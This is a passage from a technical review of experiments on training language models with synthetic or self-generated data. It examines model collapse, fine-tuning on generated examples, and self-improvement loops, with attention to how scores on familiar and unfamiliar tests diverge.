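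One question is about Spanish motives in America and includes a passage about Hernando Cortés. The original model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. After six rounds of training with 25 percent synthetic text, the model chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936. The wrong answer looked as confident as the correct one had, so only someone who knew the answer would have spotted the mistake.

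"Fluency" here means only that answers are well formed. Keisha and colleagues measured a familiar and an unfamiliar score on the same models, and both declined. The familiar score, perplexity on real Wikipedia text, got much worse, approaching 170 in one run.

The study also lacks a run that trains the model for the same number of rounds on human text alone. Repeated training on short Wikipedia fragments might by itself make a small model worse at exams. The faster decline with more synthetic text is evidence that the synthetic text contributed, but it does not show how much of the decline the synthetic text caused.

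Some of the drop may also reflect trouble with the question format. With 50 percent synthetic training text, accuracy on US history questions fell to chance by about the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but only after about the eighth when it asked for a short answer, although both prompts tested the same knowledge. The exact scores are uncertain, because the appendix gives average accuracies between 0.41 and 0.72 for the three prompt formats, while the plot of the same experiment goes no higher than 0.35.

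In a further test, Keisha and colleagues ran the cycle on Wikipedia passages related to world religions. Accuracy on religion questions fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points for general passages. Over 14 generations, that would be a loss of less than 1 point instead of almost 12. Synthetic training evidently did less harm to a subject that the training text kept covering, which fits the idea that losses are larger on less familiar material. But the comparison covers only religion questions, so it doesn't show whether the specialised model lost more on the other four subjects.

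This design is more realistic than full replacement because it keeps 50 or 75 percent human text in each round. The model still forgot facts with 75 percent human text, but without the all-human run for comparison, it is hard to say whether the model-generated quarter caused the forgetting.

### Forecasting the loss of a rare category

Running many generations is expensive, so a developer would prefer to know the risk beforehand. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tried to predict the outcome of six rounds of training mainly from models trained for one round. Their experiments used points on a plane and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, but no language models.

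In the main image experiment, 80 percent of the real images were T-shirts or tops and 20 percent were bags. Each round used 128 training images, some newly drawn from the real images and the rest generated by the previous model. A fixed classifier identified the bags among the generated images, and a bag counted as typical if the classifier scored it at least as high as the median real bag. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the share of typical bags ended below half its original value.

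They used the previous model's output rates to calculate the chance that the next training set would contain any particular number of bags. To estimate how a model responds to that number, they trained many separate models for a single round on sets with different numbers of bags and recorded what each one generated. Combining the two results gives the probability of moving from any number of bags in one round to any other number in the next, and applying these probabilities six times gives the forecast. The training sets for the separate models drew on output from a few short pilot runs, so the method needs some data from beyond the first generation.

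Some runs also added random noise to the compressed codes from which the synthetic images were decoded. The forecasts were then compared with 192 or 576 complete runs per setting.

| Real images per round, out of 128 | Noise added | Observed failures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% |

The forecasts were off by about 3 percentage points on average. A simpler forecast, which assumed each model reproduces the proportions in its training set, was off by about 11. On the points in a plane, the method worked for nine of ten types of generator. It failed for the one whose output kept drifting from round to round, because a change that builds up over later rounds is barely visible in models trained for only one.

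With 72 real images per round and added noise, counting bags would not have revealed the loss within that rare category. The classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final images as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its original value, compared with 82 percent without noise. The noise had turned some shirts into images that the classifier took for bags, and had made many typical bags less typical.

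This is the clearest case in these experiments of a coarse measure staying steady despite a loss in the same models. However, a count of bags is not equivalent to an ID test score, because it does not measure how good the images are. A general measure of distance from real images was also worse with noise, at 20.5 against 12.3. Adding fresh real data makes the design more realistic than full replacement, but 128 images of two kinds of object are very different from the text used to train a language model.

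### Replacing human data or adding to it

The most dramatic results above come from experiments that discarded the human data, but developers can keep theirs. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this objection in 2024 in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They proposed accumulating real and synthetic data instead, so that each round adds its synthetic data to all the earlier data. In the work Schaeffer and colleagues later reviewed, this kept average error bounded. Zhang and colleagues also cite several studies in which accumulation prevented complete collapse, both in repeatedly fitted normal distributions and in diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

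None of the language-model experiments described here tested accumulation. Those that kept human text mixed a fixed share of it into each round. If accumulation adds as much synthetic data each round as there was real data at the start, the human share after nine rounds is one tenth, the same as in the milder version of the Wikipedia experiment. But accumulation keeps every human example, whereas Shumailov and colleagues drew a new random tenth each round, so a fact that appeared in only one passage had a 10 percent chance of entering any given round from the human text.

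He and colleagues tested how much human data helps, using GPT-2 and X-ray reports. The first model, trained on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text. They measured the results again four generations later.

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic reports only, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
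| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic, both selected for quality or variety | 8.1 | 93 |

Perplexity was 6.8 with 50 percent real reports and 6.2 with 75 percent. Using 25 percent real data was therefore enough to undo most of the rise in perplexity, which supports the objection. But it did not restore the vocabulary, and the generated reports used even fewer different words than those from purely synthetic training. The original model had used several thousand.

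This mixed-data result comes closest to the pattern in which an average score holds while something else is lost. But it is only indirect evidence about rare cases, because a model that never writes an unusual word unprompted may still predict it correctly when the rest of a real report points to it. He and colleagues would have needed to test the mixed-data models on common and rare findings separately to tell whether they had lost the ability to handle rare ones.

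More synthetic data did not help, which agrees with the theory that further examples from the same generator cannot supply what the generator leaves out. He et al. also say that the extra data sped up the damage, but the gap between 211.5 and 346.6 is weak evidence for this because their figure of 211.5 has a reported spread of 209.

The selection method kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and the real reports that were least like the others. It roughly doubled the vocabulary compared with a random mix but left perplexity almost unchanged, so a developer who looked only at an average score on real text would have had no reason to prefer it. For the image generator, selection with 25 percent real data nearly matched the quality of an unselected mix with 50 percent.

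Including human text in every round of training may slow the loss of variety in a model's outputs without stopping it. *SIGMA* (2026) reports an experiment that trained 50 generations of models on a mix of real and synthetic text, starting each from the same base model. Their outputs for a fixed set of prompts became slightly but steadily less varied in meaning. This measure does not track accuracy, so it does not show how the models would score on familiar or unfamiliar tests.

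Keeping human data also requires identifying it. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that experiments on collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains synthetic text. He and colleagues recommend permanently labelling AI-generated text in medical records, including a minimum share of verified human records in retraining, and having a clinician approve any generated document meant for patients.

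## Experiments that fine-tune once on generated examples

A developer is more likely to fine-tune a model once on generated examples than to train a long chain of models, each on the previous one's output. Several research groups have tested a single round of fine-tuning and scored familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. Most also trained a control model on human-written data. Scores on familiar questions usually held, while scores on unfamiliar questions fell in some experiments and rose in others. The variety and difficulty of the generated examples seem to have mattered more than whether a model or a person wrote them.

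### A test of the word-overlap shortcut

Zhang and Pavlick ran the most direct test. They expected generated sentence pairs to be less diverse than human ones, and therefore to strengthen shortcuts that a model already used. They tested this with HANS, which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built in 2019. A typical item pairs "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor". The second sentence reverses who paid whom, so the correct label is "non-entailment", but a model that relies on word overlap predicts "entailment".

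The second sentence does follow in half of the HANS items, so a model that always answers "entailment" still scores 50 percent. Zhang and Pavlick therefore also reported accuracy on only the overlap items where the second sentence does not follow, since the shortcut always gives the wrong answer on these.

They first trained six versions of Llama-2-7B on different amounts of MultiNLI: none, 5,000 pairs, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 and all 391,722. They then fine-tuned each version further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs of one of three kinds:

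- human pairs from MultiNLI, which served as the control
- synthetic pairs, sampled at random from the generator's output with equal numbers of each label
- deliberately biased synthetic pairs, chosen so that every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did

As predicted, MultiNLI scores rose while HANS scores fell, but this pattern was clear only in the version that had started with 20,000 pairs. The version that had started with all 391,722 pairs also lost a fair amount on HANS, but its score did not fall steadily, and Zhang and Pavlick call that result inconclusive. With enough synthetic pairs, the less-trained versions improved on MultiNLI about as much as they did with human pairs. Neither kind helped the well-trained versions much.

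Zhang and Pavlick conclude that the results don't fully support their hypothesis, but that hypothesis compared each model with itself before fine-tuning. The comparison with the control shows a mild form of the pattern. In most settings, human pairs raised the HANS score more than synthetic pairs did, or lowered it less, while the MultiNLI scores were similar. Establishing such a gap takes many repeated runs, because models trained in the same way can differ widely on HANS.

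The biased pairs produced the worst results in almost all tests, and accuracy on the overlap items where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero. HANS can therefore detect a strengthened shortcut, and ordinary synthetic data did not strengthen it nearly as much. The number of overlap pairs in each set may explain the difference. The figures below for the human and random synthetic sets are expected counts for a 73,080-pair sample, calculated from the rates that Zhang and Pavlick report.

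| Training set | Overlap pairs labelled entailment | Overlap pairs with another label |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 400 | About 45 |
| Synthetic | About 940 | About 90 |
| Biased synthetic | 24,360 | 0 |

The generator wrote more than twice as many pairs that support the shortcut and twice as many exceptions, so the ratio of supporting pairs to exceptions rose only from about 9 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The rare exceptions did not disappear, contrary to what the simplest theory of tail loss would suggest. But Zhang and Pavlick did not check the generated labels, so some of the exceptions may be mislabeled entailment pairs.

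The control's human pairs came from MultiNLI, which had also supplied the starting models' training data, so the version trained on all of MultiNLI was only repeating old pairs. The generator had also learned from MultiNLI's full training set, so its output could pass on information from human pairs that were new to the versions trained on only part of it. For both reasons, the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when a developer has run out of human examples. It also covers only one task and one family of shortcuts.

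### Human examples can lower OOD scores too

Fine-tuning on human data alone can raise a model's in-distribution (ID) score while lowering its out-of-distribution (OOD) score. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a human-written collection based on image captions. They tested the models on SNLI and on other collections, which they divided into a harder and an easier group. They then replaced up to 15 percent of the human pairs with synthetic ones, keeping the total at 10,000. Each fine-tuned model's scores are averages over five training runs.

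| Model | Fine-tuning data | SNLI | Harder OOD tests | Easier OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| | Human | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| | Human and simple synthetic | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| | Human and complex synthetic | 92.3 | 60.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| | Human | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| | Human and simple synthetic | 92.5 | 64.4 | 83.6 |
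| | Human and complex synthetic | 92.6 | 68.7 | 83.5 |
| Command R | Human | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| | Human and simple synthetic | 91.0 | 56.5 | 83.6 |
| | Human and complex synthetic | 91.2 | 58.2 | 83.8 |

Fine-tuning on human-written pairs raised Gemini's SNLI score by 10 points but lowered its score on the harder tests by 11. GPT-4o-mini lost 5.9 points on the harder tests after training partly on simple synthetic pairs, but it also lost 5.1 when trained only on human-written pairs.

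The size of GPT-4o-mini's loss should be treated with some caution. Stacey and colleagues put a test in the harder group if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 percent on it, which tends to select tests on which fine-tuning had hurt that model. This objection does not apply to Gemini, which lost about twice as much, because the grouping did not use its scores.

Compared with the human-only control, simple synthetic pairs left the SNLI score almost unchanged, raised the easier out-of-distribution scores by 1 to 4 points and lowered the harder ones by 1 to 3. The losses on the harder tests fit the pattern of weaker performance on unfamiliar inputs, but none of the three was statistically significant. The gains on the easier tests contradict that pattern and were significant for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

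An average over several tests can also hide a larger loss on one of them. One of the harder tests contains conclusions that a speaker implies but does not state. Fine-tuning on simple synthetic pairs lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on this test from 61.4 to 52.0, while its scores on two of the other harder tests rose by about 3 points each. Gemini showed no such fall on this test, so the loss was not a general effect of the method.

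Stacey and colleagues attribute the weak results on harder tests to the generated pairs being simple. They read 50 examples of each kind and rated their difficulty from 1 to 10. The original SNLI pairs averaged 3.8, the simple synthetic pairs 3.4 and the complex ones 4.5. To get complex pairs, they had asked the model for a four-sentence first text and a second sentence that depended on several parts of it. They also had the model label each pair eight times and kept only those where all eight labels agreed.

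The complex pairs raised scores on the harder tests by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini, and both gains were significant. Command R still did slightly worse than its control. It was the only model trained on pairs written by a different model, GPT-4o-mini, because generating its own would have been too slow. The experiment does not show whether that mismatch caused the difference.

### What the generated examples cover

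Earlier work had shown that results depend on which tasks the generated examples cover. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training imitation models on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

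The result was different on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA scored 20 before any imitation training, and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad mix lowered LLaMA's score to 15. Gudibande and colleagues then trained it on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT generated in the style of the test, and its score rose to 27. A 7-billion-parameter version went from 17 to 10 with the broad mix and to 22 with the targeted pairs. Imitation therefore brought the models close to ChatGPT only when the generated data covered the task.

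The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. As Gudibande and colleagues added imitation data, the share of outputs with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent, and workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors. But the study has no control trained on human conversations. Human chat data might also have lowered the Natural Questions score, because the test calls for answers of a few words and the training data consisted of long replies. Gudibande and colleagues suspect this kind of conflict between the training data and the test. Their main conclusion was that the starting models' abilities were the biggest limit. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

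Developers can also plan the coverage in advance, as Mohammad Javad Hosseini and colleagues at Google did in *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models*. They showed a large model texts from eight domains, such as news and film reviews, and had it propose others. They chose a final list of 38 from its proposals, including legal documents, recipes and stories for children. The model then wrote short and paragraph-length texts in every domain, and a second model with 540 billion parameters added a sentence and a label to each. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of Google models, on these 685,000 examples and compared them with T5 models trained on MultiNLI.

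| T5 parameters | MultiNLI, human-trained | MultiNLI, synthetic-trained | 11 unseen tests, human-trained | 11 unseen tests, synthetic-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 83.4 | 82.2 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| 770 million | 90.8 | 90.6 | 77.8 | 84.7 |
| 11 billion | 92.1 | 91.8 | 82.8 | 85.8 |

The MultiNLI figures are accuracies. The other figures measure how reliably a model ranks texts that are consistent with a source above texts that are not, and a score of 50 is chance. Synthetic training slightly lowered scores on MultiNLI and raised them on the unseen tests, which is the reverse of the pattern this report examines. A synthetic set cut to the size of MultiNLI gave very similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the gain.

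Variety explains much of the advantage of synthetic data, at least for the largest model. When Hosseini and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on MultiNLI combined with two other existing datasets, it scored 85.7 on the unseen tests, compared with 85.8 after training on synthetic data. The smallest T5 still did much better with synthetic data, scoring 72.1 rather than 65.3. It may have benefited from knowledge that MultiNLI lacks but the far larger models that generated the data had.

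The quality of the generator mattered too. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a 3-billion-parameter model as the generator. It often copied part of a text to produce a sentence that followed from it, and often added a negation to produce a contradiction. Training on such examples would reinforce the word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposes. Zhang and Pavlick used a 7-billion-parameter generator and asked it for more pairs like those in MultiNLI, which probably helps explain why their synthetic data did less for unfamiliar inputs.

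#### Several source models instead of one

Another way to add variety is to collect answers from several models. Max Schaffelder and Albert Gatt tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They took Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 human-written replies to varied requests, and made versions with replies written by either one Llama model or four different models. They fine-tuned Llama models on each version and measured perplexity (lower is better) on held-out human replies from Dolly.

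| Fine-tuning data | Llama 8B, sources of similar size | Llama 70B, sources of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| One source model | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Four source models | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Human replies | 4.3 | 3.7 |

Fine-tuning on answers from a single model made the 8-billion-parameter Llama worse at predicting human text. Fine-tuning on answers from four models improved both Llamas, though less than human replies did. In these comparisons, Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned the same Llama that had supplied the single-source answers, so the benefit of using four models could come from learning from other models rather than from variety. Two other comparisons separate these explanations better, because the single-source answers used to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter Llama came from a smaller or larger Llama. With small source models, perplexity (lower is better) was 6.9 for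 one source and 5.1 for four. With large source models, it was 5.7 for one and 4.9 for four.

The held-out requests came from the same collection as the training requests, so this result applies to familiar inputs. It shows that source diversity can preserve a model's ability to predict varied human wording. Perplexity cannot show whether this benefit extends to accuracy on new kinds of question.

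#### Image classifiers

Generated images have sometimes helped image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures while still falling short on familiar ones. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2024), Lijie Fan and colleagues found that adding generated images improved classifiers much less than adding real photographs did, mainly because the image generators could not depict certain concepts well. But generated images were particularly useful when the test pictures differed greatly from the training photographs, likely because a general image generator has learned from drawings, paintings and other styles that a collection of photographs lacks. This wider range of styles would not help where generated images lack fine detail, as He and colleagues suspected of their generated X-rays.

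### When a model writes only the answers

Many fine-tuning sets pair human-written questions with synthetic answers. Several experiments with such sets found that training on model-written answers damaged other skills less than training on human-written ones. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 questions from one dataset at a time, with answers written by people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. They then tested each model on that dataset and on others.

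The source of the answers sometimes made a large difference. Mistral solved 41 percent of the word problems in GSM8K before training. After training on algebra problems from the MATH collection, it solved 26 percent with human answers and 55 percent with GPT-4's answers to the same problems. Training on GPT-4's answers also gave a higher score on algebra itself, 30 percent against 21. Across all the experiments, Ren and colleagues flagged 17 results as clearly below the best for the same model and test, and 14 of those came from training on human answers.

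Llama-2's results were less consistent, but some fit the pattern. After training on Claude's answers to GSM8K problems, it scored 43 percent on new GSM8K problems and 11 percent on algebra, compared with 36 and 14 percent after training on human answers. After training on Claude's answers to algebra problems, it scored slightly higher on algebra than with human answers but lower on GSM8K, 32 percent against 36. With GPT-4's answers, its scores on the unfamiliar test were only about one point lower than with human answers. The algebra test had 752 questions, so even the three-point gap there could be sampling error, though chance is a less likely explanation for the four-point gap on GSM8K.

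Ren and colleagues suggest that the model-written answers helped because they were familiar to the model being trained. Before fine-tuning, both models had much lower perplexity on answers from GPT-4 and Claude than on human answers. Extra detail does not seem to explain the benefit. When Mistral was trained on longer, step-by-step algebra answers from GPT-4, it scored 24 percent on algebra instead of 30.

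#### Testing the perplexity explanation

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* by training a model only on the predictable parts of human answers. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability that the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.4 has a perplexity of 2.5. The researchers calculated the perplexity of every token before training, then ignored errors on tokens above 2.5, which made up between a fifth and a quarter of the total. The model still read those tokens as context but did not learn to produce them.

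The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on programming or mathematics and tested them on other tasks, including science questions and database queries. For comparison, they also trained the models on the models' own correct answers. The table gives the average change on the other tasks as a percentage of the original score.

| Model and training task | Human answers | The model's own correct answers | Human answers without unlikely tokens |
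|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −34.7 | +3.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −14.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −38.2 | −8.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −36.7 | −1.7 | −2.9 |

Leaving the unlikely tokens out of human-written answers removed almost all of the performance loss. This is good evidence that whether a person or a model wrote the answers was not itself decisive, but weaker evidence that unlikely tokens cause forgetting. For Gemma on programming, leaving out a random quarter of the tokens reduced the loss from 38.2 to 8.6 percent, and leaving out the most likely quarter reduced it to 7.9 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on fewer tokens of any kind, and leaving out the unlikely ones specifically accounted for the rest.

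Training on the human answers also lowered the models' scores on the task being taught, by 2 to 23 percent of the original score, which suggests that the training settings suited human answers poorly. Wu, Tam and colleagues tried smaller learning rates, which make each training step change the model less. When Llama was trained on human programming answers with a rate 200 times smaller, its scores on other tasks fell by 1.6 percent instead of 34.7 percent, and its programming score rose slightly. The version without unlikely tokens still did a little better on both counts. Low-perplexity answers thus seem to protect a model mainly against training that changes it too much, and a well-chosen learning rate gives much of the same protection.

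Average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, also does not predict which generated text will help. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled text from several models without a prompt, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, on each sample. At one temperature setting, Qwen's own text and text from a small Llama model had almost the same average perplexity under Qwen. Training on its own text improved Qwen's scores on reasoning and mathematics, while training on the Llama text left them flat or lowered them.

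Text from a larger model in the same Qwen2.5 series helped more than text from a newer, more capable Qwen3 model. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that generated text has to be compatible with the model trained on it, although they did not measure what makes it compatible. Their result does not rule out harm from individual unlikely tokens, because two texts whose tokens are equally likely on average can contain different numbers of unlikely ones. The result also varied with the model. A small Llama model trained on its own unprompted text improved slightly on some multiple-choice tests, did not improve in mathematics and got worse at programming.

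## Experiments in which a model trains on its own correct answers

In the single-round experiments above, training a model on its own correct answers usually did little damage to its other skills. Repeating the cycle is riskier, because the model trained in one round generates the training data for the next. Wu and colleagues reported a "self-improvement reversal", in which a model's scores on familiar tests rise while the variety of its answers and its performance on unfamiliar problems fall. Later experiments support only parts of this finding.

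### The training loop

Wu and colleagues ran the cycle on four collections of questions, including the word problems in GSM8K. They first fine-tuned the original model on the human-written solutions supplied with the questions. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to each question, and they trained it further on a set built from those answers.

The experiments used three methods for this further training. SFT used only the correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. DPO makes the correct answer more probable relative to the incorrect one and limits how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy. The third method alternated between SFT and DPO.

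Mistral-7B scored 61.8 percent on GSM8K after training on the human-written solutions. Its best later score was 68.9 with SFT, 71.0 with DPO and 72.8 with the alternating method. These scores are slightly inflated, because each comes from the round that did best on the test itself. Scores tended to level off or fall slightly after four or five rounds.

Meanwhile, the answers became more alike. Wu and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences, the similarity in meaning between answers, and the share of distinct equations. Variety fell on every measure and with every method, among both correct and incorrect answers.

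Some of this loss may come from the amount of training. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that longer SFT of Gemma-2-2B concentrated its answers to each GSM8K question on a single line of reasoning. Wu and colleagues did not train a model for equally long on human solutions, so their results can't separate the effect of longer training from the effect of training on the model's own answers. The loss is at least partly avoidable. In *DIVE* (2025), a version of the loop that selected answers for variety kept them more varied than the plain loop did, and the gap grew with each round.

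### Problems the first model could already solve

Wu and colleagues tested whether a higher GSM8K score meant that the model had learned to solve harder problems. They compared a model trained only on human solutions with a later model, with both always choosing the most likely next token. They collected the test problems that only the later model solved, which they called the improvement set. They then sampled up to 64 answers to each of these problems from the earlier model, and at least one was correct for nearly every problem.

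One GSM8K problem asks how many grams of chips a person can eat with 200 calories left, if a 300-gram bag holds five servings of 250 calories each. The correct answer is 48. Early models' most likely answer was 1,050, though 48 appeared among their sampled answers. Later models' most likely answer was 48.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the loop mostly teaches a model to select correct answers it could already produce. Their reading is reasonable, but the test is lenient, because a model that solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64. Making that model reliably correct on the problem is a large gain for anyone who asks only once. CommonsenseQA, one of the four collections, has five options per question, so 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

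### Transfer to algebra

For the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, Wu and colleagues took the Mistral models trained on GSM8K and gave them the MATH algebra problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds with SFT and with the alternating method. With DPO it rose, but the gap between easy and hard problems widened. They measured the gap as

group disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1.

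In the invented example below, every level has the same number of problems.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 23 | 0.75 |
| After, outcome A | 52 | 36 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 26 | 0.88 |
| After, outcome B | 60 | 40 | 25 | 18 | 12 | 31 | 0.80 |

In outcome A, the average rises by 3 points even though the model solves fewer of the hardest problems. Wu and colleagues interpret their DPO result this way, saying that the gain on simple problems came with a loss on complex ones. But group disparity also rises in outcome B, where the model improves at every level. A rise in disparity therefore does not show that accuracy on the hardest problems fell, so it is better to check accuracy at each level.

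The losses with SFT are more direct evidence, but they could have several causes. The algebra problems come from a different source than GSM8K and are also harder, so either unfamiliarity or difficulty could explain the losses. The experiment also has no control trained on human solutions for the extra rounds. Ren and colleagues found that such training can cause similar losses in the same model.

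The training settings may also explain part of the difference between SFT and DPO. For Mistral, Wu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for DPO, and they made three passes over each round's data for SFT but one for DPO. The two methods' learning rates are not directly comparable, but a much smaller learning rate removed most of the forgetting in the experiments on low-perplexity answers described earlier, so SFT may have changed the model more.

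Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran the alternating method on GSM8K with a larger model, Llama-2-70B, whose accuracy on MATH rose over the rounds. They suggest that larger models generalise better under this kind of training. But they also switched to low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so model size was not the only difference.

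They also suggest that the falling variety of solutions may be what limits OOD performance, but their own results fit this poorly. Variety fell in the 70-billion-parameter model while its OOD accuracy rose, and the same happened to Mistral under DPO.

### Easy questions fill the training set

A simpler explanation for a widening gap between easy and hard problems is that keeping only correct answers favors easy questions. With 50 attempts per question, a question that the model solves 90 percent of the time contributes about 45 correct answers. A question it solves 2 percent of the time contributes one on average, and has a 36 percent chance of contributing none. Supervised fine-tuning on all the correct answers therefore gives the easy question about 45 times the weight of the hard one, although both appeared once in the original collection. If training then makes the model better at easy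 questions, the imbalance grows in the next round. This resembles the loss of rare cases under repeated sampling, except that here a question disappears because it is hard.

*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) measured such an imbalance in models that answer questions about images. The original questions were evenly spread over five levels of difficulty. Of the correct answers the model generated, 51.1 percent were for the easiest level and almost none were for the hardest. Over further rounds, questions that the model always got right took up a growing share of the data.

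DPO is less exposed to this problem because it needs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so a question that the model gets right all 50 times supplies no pairs. Questions that the model never solves still drop out, as they do under SFT. This difference from SFT might help explain why DPO transferred better to algebra, though Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Training on too many easy questions may also lower scores on familiar tests. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026), the starting model solved between 6 and 78 percent of the questions, depending on the set. Test accuracy tended to fall over successive training rounds when the questions were very easy, and became unstable when they were very hard.

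### Correct labels and two kinds of variety

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop in which the model judged its own solutions without known answers and trained on those it accepted. In experiments on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5-7B, pass@k rose over the rounds for small k but fell for large k.

They then repeated the loop with known answers in place of the model's own judgements, and the fall at large k disappeared. It returned when they used a 72-billion-parameter model, which was a better judge but still accepted some wrong answers.

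Song and colleagues attribute the fall to the model converging on wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. If the judge accepts the wrong answer, training makes it more common, and the correct one may vanish. If it does, pass@64 on that problem drops from 96 percent to zero, but pass@1 drops by only 5 points, which gains on other problems can easily offset. Checking against known answers prevents this by keeping the wrong answer out of the training set.

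Wu and colleagues also used known answers, yet they found that variety fell. The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

This formula doesn't depend on how the correct solutions differ. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of being correct, pass@16 is 97 percent whether the model knows one method or ten. Even with a filter whose labels are correct, the model can therefore keep the same chance of finding a correct answer while its solutions become more alike.

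Models with similar pass@k scores can differ in how varied their correct solutions are. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), Rath, Dandekar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems in two ways. In one, the model wrote eight answers to each problem and trained on the shortest correct one; in the other, it trained with GRPO. Pass@32 was about 97 percent in both cases, but the share of distinct three-word sequences among correct solutions was 15 percent lower after GRPO than after training on the shortest answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports that self-distillation can also produce a high pass@8 with solutions that differ little in meaning.

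Song and colleagues tested only on the kind of problem used in training, so their result doesn't show that correct labels prevent losses on unfamiliar inputs. Wrong labels can do harm, but that harm can also show up in familiar test scores. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), small networks that had learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits wrote their own 11-digit training examples. When a network made many mistakes, adding more of its examples lowered its accuracy on both 11-digit sums and unfamiliar 12-digit sums.

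### Later tests on harder problems

Nobody appears to have repeated Wu and colleagues' algebra test directly, but several later studies trained models on their own answers and tested them on harder problems. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who is who. Puzzles with more people are harder. They trained Google's Gemma 3 models with DPO on puzzles with two or three people, using only answers that the model had judged itself. A control used the same method with correct labels.

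The table gives accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column applies Wu and colleagues' measure to the easiest and hardest groups.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 0.83 |
| Own judgements | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 0.75 |
| Correct labels | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 0.73 |

Training on easy puzzles raised scores on hard ones and narrowed the relative gap between them. After three rounds of training on its own judgements, the model scored 19.7 percent on the hardest group. This is good evidence that training on self-generated answers does not always sacrifice harder problems. The test is less demanding than the algebra one, because the harder puzzles follow the same rules as the easy ones. The 1-billion-parameter model mostly got worse, but on easy and hard puzzles alike.

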